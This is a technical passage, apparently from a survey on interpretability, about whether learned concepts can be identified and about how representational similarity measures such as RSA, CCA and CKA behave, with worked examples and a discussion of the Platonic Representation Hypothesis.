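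The general result also covers some cases with noisy activations, but noise adds another ambiguity. Suppose a neuron is active for half of all inputs. Its concept might be present in exactly those inputs, or it might be present in three quarters of all inputs, with the neuron inactive for a third of the inputs that contain it. The neuron is active equally often in both cases. Squires and Ravikumar avoid this problem by restricting the noise, for example by assuming that every candidate model adds Gaussian noise of the same known size and shape.

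Standard sparse autoencoders do not enforce the independence condition, but researchers can test it after training. An exact test is impractical for large dictionaries, so Squires and Ravikumar suggest bounds based on how closely any two directions align. If no two directions have a cosine above 0.1 (where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel), any ten are independent, which is enough for inputs with up to five concepts. If even one pair has a cosine of 0.9, the bound guarantees the condition only for inputs with one concept, although the dictionary might still meet it for inputs with more.

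Passing the test proves only that no other dictionary meeting the same conditions fits the data. A different kind of model might fit equally well. Training may also fail to find the unique solution, and autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starts can learn quite different features.

### Recovering the space but not the axes

Klindt and colleagues show how side information can undo nonlinear mixing without identifying individual concepts. Their theorem is about LeJEPA, which trains a network on unlabelled images or video to give similar embeddings to two views of the same thing, such as neighbouring video frames. The network must also spread its embeddings over a round Gaussian cloud, because otherwise it could give every input the same embedding.

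The theorem assumes that the world has n independent Gaussian latent variables and that the embeddings have n dimensions. Between the two views, each latent variable z changes to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is new Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how similar the views are. An unknown nonlinear process then turns the latent variables into what the network sees. If the network can undo this process, the embeddings with the lowest possible training loss are a rotation of the true latent variables, possibly mirrored.

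The proof splits each coordinate of the embedding into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The correlation between the two views is ρ for the linear part, ρ² for the quadratic part and ρ³ for the cubic part. If ρ is 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. A coordinate whose variance is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.882, so the network can raise the correlation to 0.9 by removing the quadratic part. Removing any other nonlinear part also raises the correlation, so the best map is linear. Because the embeddings must also form a round cloud, that map can only be a rotation. This rules out the spiral, which turns two views by different angles when they lie at different distances from the centre.

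LeJEPA recovers the space that the latent variables span, but not the individual variables, because the same rotation ambiguity remains as in ICA. Comon's theorem can't resolve it, since the theorem allows at most one Gaussian variable and here they are all Gaussian. We also can't simply assume a non-Gaussian world, because Klindt and colleagues proved that, among worlds with independent latent variables, additive noise and the same distribution in both views, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. For some purposes, the space is enough. For example, a robot can still plan the shortest route to a goal, because rotations preserve distances.

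In simulations with between 2 and 1,024 latent variables, a linear map from LeJEPA's embeddings predicted the true variables with an R² above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A linear map from the raw observations reached between about 0.73 and 0.78. The researchers also trained networks on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, a linear map from the angles to the embeddings reached an R² of 0.95. When the angles came from an arm carrying out a task, R² never exceeded 0.50. The second set of angles violated several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from non-Gaussian variables.

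### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes no assumption about linear mixing or the shape of the distribution. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. The models assign the same probability to every pair of observations but may use different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

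The answer depends on two properties:

- A latent variable *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent once we know its value. It then accounts for everything we could learn about one observation from the other.
- A latent variable is *redundant* if X₁ alone is enough to determine it, and so is X₂ alone.

A *natural latent* has both properties, at least approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate portions of the gas, we can determine the temperature from either one. Once we know the temperature, the molecules in one portion give almost no further information about those in the other.

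Their central theorem is that any latent variable M that mediates determines every redundant latent variable R. Because R is redundant, we can calculate it from either X₁ or X₂, and the two results always agree. Because M mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of M is fixed, so the two results must be independent as well. Independent results can always agree only if they never vary. If R could still be "hot" or "cold" with equal probability, for example, the two results would disagree half the time. So R has exactly one value for each value of M, which makes it a function of M.

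If Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's mediates, hers is therefore a function of his. If both are natural, each determines the other.

### A coin's bias from two batches of flips

Real observations seldom make a latent variable perfectly redundant, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. They measure errors in *bits* of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip before we see the result. The uncertainty about R that remains once we know M is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

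Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times (X₁) and then another 1,000 times (X₂). Beforehand, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is a mediator with zero mediation error.

We take R to be whether most of the flips in the first batch are heads. The first batch determines R exactly, and the second batch nearly always has the same majority. The majorities could differ if the coin is very close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so this affects roughly 6% of possible biases. In those cases, the second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty about R, so the average over all biases is around 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058.

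The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the errors for the two batches separately improves the bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch contributes no error.

The majority is not itself a natural latent, since it doesn't mediate between the batches. Knowing that most flips were heads doesn't tell us whether to expect 550 or 950 heads in the other batch. The bias is a better candidate, but it is not perfectly redundant. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates that a second batch of equal size adds half a bit to our knowledge of the bias, however large the batches are, because doubling the data halves the variance of our estimate. That half-bit concerns the finest digits of the bias. Rounding them off makes the bias easier to recover from one batch, but the rounded value no longer explains the whole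 connection between the batches.

This trade-off is common. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) describes a case in which Alice and Bob see the same random bit, except that 1% of the time Bob's bit is replaced with a new random one. Alice's bit still carries 0.955 bits of information about Bob's, but there is no informative quantity that Alice and Bob can each calculate with certainty from their own bit, so no exact natural latent exists. For two Gaussian observations that are almost perfectly correlated, no latent variable can bring both errors below about a fifth of a bit. Guarantees about real concepts will therefore nearly always be approximate.

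### How general the guarantee is

Wentworth and Lorell also claim that, without further restrictions on Bob, these are the most general conditions that guarantee translation. Suppose Alice's latent variable mediates, and she wants it to be a function of any mediating latent variable Bob might use. Bob could use a copy of X₁, which mediates because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use a copy of X₂, so hers must be a function of X₂ too. Her latent variable is therefore redundant as well as mediating, which makes it natural.

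The proof is correct, but it relies on letting Bob use a latent variable as crude as a copy of all his data, which a trained network with limited capacity might never do. Concepts that are not natural may therefore still translate between real models, though this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Naturalness also doesn't always separate one concept from another. Suppose two patches of a photograph each reveal the colour of a bicycle and the brightness of the light. The natural latent is colour and brightness together, and any reversible scrambling of the pair is just as natural. We could isolate the colour by choosing two observations that share only the colour, such as two photographs of the bicycle in unrelated lighting. So which concepts are natural depends on how we divide the world into observations, and the theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on the division.

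### The objection from tiny mixtures

The theorem still holds with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Alice and Bob must make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) had already given a counterexample showing that nearly equal predictions are not enough.

A channel takes in a random message of one million bits and outputs another million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated to it. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits in the message.

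The message itself is a natural latent for Alice, while an empty latent variable is natural for Bob because he sees no connection to explain. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. But Alice's contains a million bits of information and Bob's contains none, so no translation can recover hers from his.

How damaging this is depends on whether these predictions count as close. Fifty bits is small compared with the message, but a single message and its output would be enough to change either agent's mind. The example also works only if the agents are this confident. If each gave the other's view a probability near one half, their predictions would be much closer, but neither latent variable would be even approximately natural. The example refutes any general rule that natural latents differ by no more than some modest multiple of the KL divergence, but it doesn't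 show that two models with very similar predictions are likely to have unrelated concepts.

Some readers of the post replied that concepts should change in such a case. For example, a short scientific paper can settle a dispute between two theories of the brain, and researchers who read it may then describe the brain in quite different terms. Another reply was that a sensible agent would keep a separate latent variable for each hypothesis about the channel, along with the probability of each hypothesis.

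In his post, Wentworth considers replacing KL divergence with another measure, or requiring latents to stay natural when beliefs change slightly. One way to meet that requirement is to build the latent variable by *resampling*, drawing a new version of each observation from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the resampled latent variables still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any particular value implies about the observations. A July 2024 addition to the post extends this result to all pairs of distributions, but the bound grows with the number of observed variables, and Wentworth calls it mediocre.

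*A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) gives another partial answer. If a latent variable stays approximately natural however we weight a mixture of several distributions, it is also approximately natural for each distribution separately. Requiring this robustness would exclude both latent variables in the channel example, because each has an error of about half a million bits when the two views have equal weight. These results show how to avoid some bad cases, but they don't restore the simple theorem for agents whose predictions differ slightly.

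### Which assumptions researchers can check

Researchers can examine a trained model's activations and any concepts they extract from them, but usually not the process that produced the data.

| Approach | What researchers can check | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ICA | Whether the recovered variables look independent and non-Gaussian | That the activations are linear mixtures of the concepts |
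| Sparse dictionaries | How well the dictionary reconstructs the activations, and a bound on how many of its directions are independent | That the true concepts are sparse and occur in every required combination |
| LeJEPA | Whether the embeddings form a round Gaussian cloud | The number of latent variables in the world, their distribution and how they change between views |
| Natural latents | Whether each observation predicts the latent variable, and whether the observations still predict each other once we know it | That the other agent's latent variables mediate between the same observations |

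A good result on these checks can still be misleading. The spiral produces independent coordinates, so an independence test would not detect that they are tangled. LeJEPA's training makes its embeddings Gaussian, so their distribution is not evidence that the world's latent variables are Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that observations alone cannot establish whether they are, and that the same is true of ICA's non-Gaussian assumption. They also proved a bound on the error when training is imperfect, but calculating it requires ρ, which they knew only because they built the simulations.

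The conditions for natural latents are easier to test because they concern observations and a latent variable that researchers can calculate. Redundancy is easier to confirm than mediation, since a predictor that recovers the latent variable from each observation is direct evidence of redundancy. Evidence for mediation is weaker because a predictor that finds no remaining connection between the observations may have missed one. When the other agent is a person, researchers can't run these tests on the latent variables in that person's head.

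## What do representational similarity scores measure, and what do they miss?

Researchers usually measure how closely two trained models match by running the same inputs through both and calculating a similarity score, a single number for all the activations. More than thirty such measures are in use, according to *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter by the neuroscientist Alex Williams. They can give very different results for the same two models because they ignore different transformations.

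### Five common measures

We write xᵢ for the activation that input i produces in one model and yᵢ for its activation in the other. We first subtract each neuron's average over all n inputs, so adding a constant vector to all of a model's activations does not change the results below.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of inputs inside each model and correlates the two lists of distances:

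RSA = corr[d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(yᵢ, yⱼ)] over all pairs of inputs i and j.

Researchers choose the distance d and the type of correlation, often Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. Laakso and Cottrell compared neural networks by their internal distances in 2000, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced RSA in neuroscience in 2008 to compare measurements that have no units in common.

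*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which Roeder and colleagues used to compare GPT-2 models, starts with the two weighted sums of neurons, one from each model, that correlate most strongly:

ρ₁ = the largest possible corr(a·xᵢ, b·yᵢ) for any weights a and b.

It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there is one pair for each neuron in the smaller model. The score is the average correlation across all the pairs.

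*Procrustes distance* is the mismatch that remains after the best possible rotation or reflection Q:

distance = the smallest possible √(Σ |xᵢQ − yᵢ|²).

Zero means a perfect match. If one model has fewer neurons, researchers can fill up its activations with zeros.

*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is a measure that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for neural networks. It compares two tables of dot products, K(i, j) = xᵢ·xⱼ and L(i, j) = yᵢ·yⱼ:

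CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √(Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²), where each sum runs over all i and j.

The result is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. Williams points out that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, although researchers routinely treat them as separate tools.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* compares only which inputs lie close together. For each input, we list its k nearest neighbours in each model, count how many appear on both lists and divide by k. The score is the average over all inputs.

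### Stretching one axis

Suppose four photographs cover every combination of fur or no fur and whiskers or no whiskers. Model 1 has one neuron for each property and places the photographs at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Model 2 is identical except that its fur values are three times as large, which gives (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). If Model 1's cat score uses the readout weights (1, 2), Model 2 can use (⅓, 2) and produce the same score for every photograph.

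CCA gives a perfect 1, because the two fur neurons correlate perfectly and so do the two whisker neurons. To calculate CKA, we take the photograph with fur and whiskers and compute its dot products with itself, with the photograph that differs only in whiskers, with the one that differs only in fur, and with the one that differs in both. They are 2, 0, 0 and −2 in Model 1, and 10, 8, −8 and −10 in Model 2. The other photographs give the same numbers, so one row of each table is enough:

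CKA = (2 × 10 + 0 × 8 + 0 × (−8) + (−2) × (−10)) / √(8 × 328) = 40 / 51.2 ≈ 0.78.

| Measure | Ignores rotations and reorderings | Ignores scaling of all neurons by one factor | Ignores every invertible linear map | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distances, rank correlation) | Yes | Yes | No | 0.87 |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only if researchers first bring both models to the same size | No | 4 (a perfect match is 0) |
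| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.78 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (straight-line distances, k = 2) | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |

The invariances follow the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, adjusted for the centring and distances chosen here. The RSA score would drop from 0.87 to 0.56 if we used an ordinary correlation instead of ranks, so the name of the measure doesn't fully determine the score. The perfect score for nearest neighbours means little with so few photographs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, which is two thirds here, and that scores can rise with a model's width and depth alone.

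### Which differences should count

CCA and CKA give different scores in the example because they measure different things. CCA measures whether a linear map can recover each model's activations from the other's, which is possible here. CKA also depends on how much of the variation each property accounts for, and its score is lower because fur accounts for half of the variation in Model 1 but 90% in Model 2. The choice of measure therefore determines which differences between models affect the score.

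Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that similarity scores should ignore any invertible linear transformation of a representation, because the next layer can undo it. The theorem about models with identical outputs also determines their representations only up to such a transformation.

Kornblith and colleagues object that a measure with this property can't distinguish between representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. If the activations are linearly independent, as they usually are in such a layer, some invertible linear map takes them to any other independent set. Two unrelated models would then get a perfect score. Using more inputs can solve this, but some layers have more neurons than the training set has examples.

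Their other objection is that stretching the axes affects training. In a linear model, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random starts also tend to develop similar high-variance directions, so the lengths of the axes are not just accidents of how a network stores information. CKA takes these lengths into account, which CCA does not.

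If a similarity measure is unchanged by rotations and by stretching each axis separately, it is also unchanged by every invertible linear map. This is because every such map consists of a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, if we again count reflections as rotations.

A score that keeps the lengths can change when the outputs don't. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, note that this happens in general when one layer is rescaled and a later one compensates. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found that two-layer linear networks can have the same function but different representations, or similar representations but different functions. But networks that keep working when noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom, and must use representations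 specific to their task. If real networks need this robustness, a high similarity score may reflect a shared way of resisting noise as well as a shared function.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) agrees that RSA and CKA respond to features that are irrelevant to the task, but argues that researchers can correct for them and recover a shared core geometry, at least for hard tasks. It cites a correlation of only 0.64 between uncorrected RSA and CKA scores across a collection of models.

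### Four neurons on a ring

Even a measure that ignores rotations can make equivalent networks look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with inputs that lie on a ring, such as the directions of an arrow. Four neurons respond to the direction x according to

hᵢ(x) = max(0, cos(x − θᵢ)),

where θᵢ is the direction that neuron i prefers. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, at φ, φ + 90, φ + 180 and φ + 270 degrees. The offset φ turns all four together.

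We can compare the network's responses to arrows at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If φ is 0, each arrow activates one neuron with strength 1 and no two arrows share a neuron, so the dot product of any two arrows' activations is 0. If φ is 45 degrees, each arrow activates two neurons with strength 0.71. Neighbouring arrows share one neuron, so the dot product of their activations is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. In general, the dot product for neighbouring arrows is sin φ × cos φ when φ is between 0 and 90 degrees. On these four inputs, linear CKA between the networks with offsets of 0 and 45 degrees is only about 0.82.

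The offset doesn't affect how well the network can encode the arrow. Subtracting the activations of neurons with opposite preferences gives cos(x − φ) and sin(x − φ), which determine the direction exactly. A linear readout can correct for φ by rotating its weights.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved that this holds for any task that respects the symmetry. A task does so if all directions are equally common, turning the input turns the correct answer in the same way, and the penalty for an error stays the same when the model's answer and the correct answer are turned together. Changing the offset then only changes which arrow produces which activation. Every error under the old offset corresponds to an error with the same penalty under the new one, so the average penalty is the same. If the task treats some directions differently, for example because north has a special meaning, the offset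 can matter.

### When a turn of the input is not a rotation inside

Two sets of activations have the same dot products exactly when a single rotation or reflection turns one set into the other. For the offset to leave the similarity table unchanged, there must therefore be one matrix O, the same for every input, such that

h(x − φ) = O h(x).

Here h(x) is the activation of the network whose offset is 0. A network with two neurons that compute cos x and sin x meets this condition, because turning the arrow by any angle turns its activation by the same angle. In the four-neuron network, a turn of 90 degrees only reorders the neurons, which is also a rotation in the broad sense. But a turn of 45 degrees doesn't rotate the activations, because a rotation would preserve the angles between them. The activations for two neighbouring arrows change from (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), which are at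 right angles, to (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), which are 60 degrees apart.

This does not contradict the theorems about equal outputs. The readout uses only two of the four dimensions, so the diversity condition fails. The two dimensions that affect the output are the same up to a rotation, but the similarity table also includes the other two.

The size of the problem depends on how many neurons share the ring. For neurons as broadly tuned as these, the range of the normalised similarities is (2/n) tan(180°/n) when the number of neurons n is a multiple of four. That is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for sixteen. Narrower tuning makes the range larger. The range can still be large with many neurons, because training can leave most of them redundant. In some of the researchers' simulations with 15 neurons, noisy training aligned the neurons into four groups, and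 in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four.

The researchers then trained 1,000 small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The neurons' preferred angles were spread roughly evenly around the circle, with a different offset in each network. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the size of the offset correlated with the similarity between two images 25 degrees apart (0.76) but not with reconstruction error (0.03). CKA between two networks fell as their offsets moved apart (a correlation of −0.91). Much of the apparent difference between these networks was therefore unrelated to how well they reconstructed the images.

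The evidence about larger models is weaker. In three pretrained vision models (ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2), changing the starting angle of a series of rotated images changed CKA. But these models were trained on ordinary photographs, in which objects are more often upright than upside down, so different offsets may not be equivalent for them. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth present the result only to show that the effect can occur in such models. They also point out that a researcher may want to detect the offset, since it determines whether each of the four arrows activates its own neuron or a mixture of neurons.

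### High scores from a single pixel

The opposite error is a high score for two systems that rely on different properties of the input. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this the *mimic effect* in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022). Suppose one system responds only to how shiny objects are and another only to their shape. If objects with similar shine also have similar shapes, both systems will place the same objects close together, and RSA will give a high score.

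To test this, the researchers trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained others on copies of those photographs with one added pixel whose position revealed the category. In one version, they chose the ten positions so that categories far apart inside the ordinary classifier also had pixels far apart in the image.

The classifiers trained with the pixel labelled images perfectly when it was present and did no better than chance without it, while the ordinary classifier ignored it. Yet on images with the pixel, the RSA score between the ordinary classifier and the one whose pixel positions matched its distances was about as high as between two ordinary classifiers. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to those distances, or when the researchers removed the pixel from the test images.

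A similar test used recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. Networks that relied only on a small added patch matched these recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs. A high RSA score between a brain and a network is therefore poor evidence that both recognise objects in the same way.

Because the researchers placed the pixels and patches deliberately, the result shows that scores can mislead, but not how often they do. Dujmović and colleagues argue that ordinary datasets can produce the same problem. Dogs and cats are more alike in shape, colour and texture than either is to an aeroplane, so a system that uses only texture can have much the same large-scale arrangement as one that uses only shape. More photographs of the same kind won't reveal which feature a system uses, but changing the texture while keeping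 the shape would. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), the same team recommends this kind of theory-driven image manipulation for RSA studies.

### How the choice of inputs changes the result

Inputs can change a comparison even when nobody has planted a cue in them. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) measured this with vowels in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*. Researchers can calculate how vowels are arranged from their sound, using the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract to plot each vowel as a point in a plane. They used RSA to compare the distances between these points with the distances inside 27 representations, in 15 languages.

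| Representation | Median RSA with the acoustic arrangement |
|---|---|
| Pretrained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Spectral features that involve no learning | 0.85 |
| Untrained networks | 0.50 |
| A model trained on images | 0.33 |

Simple signal processing scores 0.85 without any training, and a network with random weights reaches 0.50, so a score of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds.

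Khaous and Wisniewski wanted to measure the gap between pretrained models and spectral features, which was about 0.05. Choosing a different set of the same number of vowels changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, while increasing the number of vowels from 5 to 28 changed it by only 0.005. The rankings of models were stable across these choices, but the rankings of languages were not. A researcher who reports the measure but not how the inputs were selected therefore omits something that can matter more than the effect under study.

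### Why a high score doesn't match concepts

If we rotate Model 1 by 45 degrees, neither neuron now stands for fur or whiskers, but every measure in the table gives a perfect result because it ignores rotations. RSA, CKA and nearest neighbours also give only a number and no map between the models. CCA and Procrustes do fit maps, which can carry a known fur direction from one model to the other. But like the linear map between models with identical outputs, these maps don't show which directions are concepts.

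In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested how much the organisation of neurons can change without affecting similarity scores. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, half of them with an added training objective that pushed neurons to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They then compared 20 networks of each kind with ordinary ones.

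| Compared with ordinary networks | Ordinary training | Specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (as a score where 1 is perfect) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how neurons are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. It came from a measure that applies Gromov-Wasserstein matching to distances between neurons rather than between inputs, so it can detect whether the neurons form separate groups. The reorganisation also had some effect on behaviour. The specialised networks correctly identified 28% of heavily blurred digits, compared with 32% for the ordinary ones.

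A high score doesn't guarantee that both models contain the same concepts. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear readouts of two models agree, averaged over many tasks. That average can be high even when one particular readout fails completely.

In the stretched example, deleting the whisker information from Model 2 moves the photographs to (3, 0), (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (−3, 0). CKA between the damaged and intact versions of Model 2 is still 0.994, because whiskers accounted for little of the variation. CKA between Model 1 and the intact Model 2 is only 0.78, even though a linear probe can recover the same properties from both. The higher score therefore goes to the pair between which a whisker probe can't be transferred. A safety-relevant concept that takes up little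 of a model's activation space could also disappear with little effect on the score.

### Scores for single inputs

A single score for a whole dataset also doesn't show which inputs two models represent similarly. *Barycentric alignment*, which Saha and colleagues used to match images across 21 classifiers, can score each input separately. It averages all the models' activations, rotates each model's activations to fit that average as closely as possible, and then averages the rotated activations. It repeats the last two steps until the average barely changes. The final average, called the *barycentre*, gives all the models a shared set of coordinates.

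The fitted rotations can then map a new input's activations from each model into the shared space. The input's agreement score is the cosine similarity between these rotated activations, averaged over all pairs of models. Unlike RSA or CKA, this score does not depend on which other test inputs the researchers chose, although the rotations still depend on the inputs used to fit them.

Saha and colleagues found that models agreed most about clear, typical examples of a category and least about cluttered or ambiguous images. The same images tended to produce high agreement within different groups of models, such as convolutional networks and transformers, but not among untrained networks, so the pattern comes mostly from learning. Agreement was not significantly related to how memorable, nameable or recognisable people found the images.

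For language models, agreement was highest on conventional sentences about everyday actions and places, and lowest on technical statements and fragments of web pages. The strongest single predictor of agreement was how probable a sentence was, but the correlation was only 0.19 after accounting for other properties. Sentences that were easier to picture also scored slightly higher.

The method allows only rotations, so it counts stretching as disagreement. In the example with fur and whiskers, every photograph would score 0.89 even though the two models contain the same information. Each score also covers the input's whole activation, so it can show that the models differ on a photograph but not which concept is responsible.

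## Are models converging on one geometry, and can it be used to translate between them?

Similarity scores can also track whether models in general are becoming more alike. In 2024 a team at MIT proposed that models of every kind, as they improve, are approaching one shared arrangement of the things they represent. If so, that arrangement might let us translate one model's activations into another's by blind matching. Later work has narrowed the claim about convergence, but blind translation between text models works well.

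### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that networks with different training data and different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows because they are incomplete records of the same world. According to the hypothesis, a model that learns enough from either kind of record will come to represent that world, and will therefore resemble a model that learned from the other.

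Most of the evidence came from mutual nearest neighbours, the score that counts how many of an input's closest neighbours two models share. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and grouped them by how many tasks in a standard benchmark each could solve. The strongest models resembled one another more than the weak ones did.

One comparison of vision with language used captioned images from Wikipedia. Each image went through a vision model, and its caption went through a language model trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models. More detailed captions also made the match closer. Language models that matched DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, more closely did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

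Even so, the agreement between vision and language reached only 0.16, where 1 is perfect. At that score, two lists of ten neighbours share fewer than two on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### Why larger models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Every task a model must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that performs many tasks. A larger network can compute more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Training also favours simple solutions, which should keep large networks from learning needlessly complicated ones that differ from each other.

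These reasons depend on good solutions resembling one another. In the clock-face construction, two classifiers can both have nearly perfect loss but unrelated embeddings, so low loss alone can't explain convergence. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like performance and prefer designs that run well on existing hardware. This could make models alike even if other good representations exist.

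In an idealised world, convergence follows mathematically. Huh and colleagues consider *contrastive* training, in which a network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best dot product for the observations a and b is

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together and c is the same for every pair. Suppose snow and mountains each appear in 10% of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1%. If they actually do so in 5%, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.6.

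Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and neither loses any information. The picture and the sentence then have the same probabilities, so a picture model and a text model learn the same table of dot products, apart from the constant. Once we subtract each neuron's average, the two models differ only by a rotation.

Huh and colleagues found some evidence of convergence in representations of colour. They learned one representation from the way colours occur together in photographs and took others from language models. The colours were laid out in roughly the same way in each, and the layouts resembled CIELAB, a colour space based on human perception.

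Real pictures and sentences do lose information. It is hard to photograph the thought "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) raise two further doubts in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. The table would cover billions of items, but embeddings have at most a few thousand dimensions, and they know of no evidence that such a table could fit into so few. They also find it unclear why the formula should apply to language models, which don't learn by contrasting pairs.

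### Why wide and deep models score higher

Global measures such as CKA rise as models improve, as we would expect if models were converging on the same table of dot products. But Gröger and colleagues found that much of the increase comes from the models' width and depth.

Two models whose activations are random and unrelated to the input get a higher CKA score the wider they are. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each activation has a large dot product with itself and small ones with all the others. Both models' tables therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere, and this shared pattern raises their CKA score. If both models have d neurons that vary equally, and we use n inputs, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 neurons, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.8 for 4,096.

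Depth can affect the similarity score because researchers seldom know which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models require 144 comparisons, and two 48-layer models require 2,304, which gives more opportunities for a high score by chance. In simulations with unrelated models, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA score rose with the number of layers.

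Neighbour overlap is much less sensitive to width. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, because each list contains k of the n − 1 other inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.0098, so a score of 0.16 is about 16 times chance for a single pair of layers. Choosing the best of many layer pairs raises the chance level somewhat.

### The shuffling correction

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what chance alone produces. They leave one model's activations in place and shuffle the other's among the inputs, so that a photograph of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge. Each model keeps its own geometry, but the shuffle destroys any real correspondence. They repeat this many times and find the threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the real score is s, the corrected score is

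(s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t.

A CKA score of 0.6 is corrected to 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but to 0.56 if it is 0.1. When the reported score is the highest among many pairs of layers, the correction applies each shuffle to all the layers and again takes the highest score, so it accounts for the selection of the best pair.

They then repeated the comparison of vision and language on 204 model pairs and 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly each measure was related to the language model's ability.

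| Measure | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

After correction, the global measures still show some relation, but their scores no longer rise steadily with model size. Agreement about neighbours still rises steadily. The models agree on which inputs are close together but not on how close they are, since a version of CKA that responds mainly to small distances showed no alignment after correction. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern between language and video models, although only the larger video models showed the rise in neighbour agreement.

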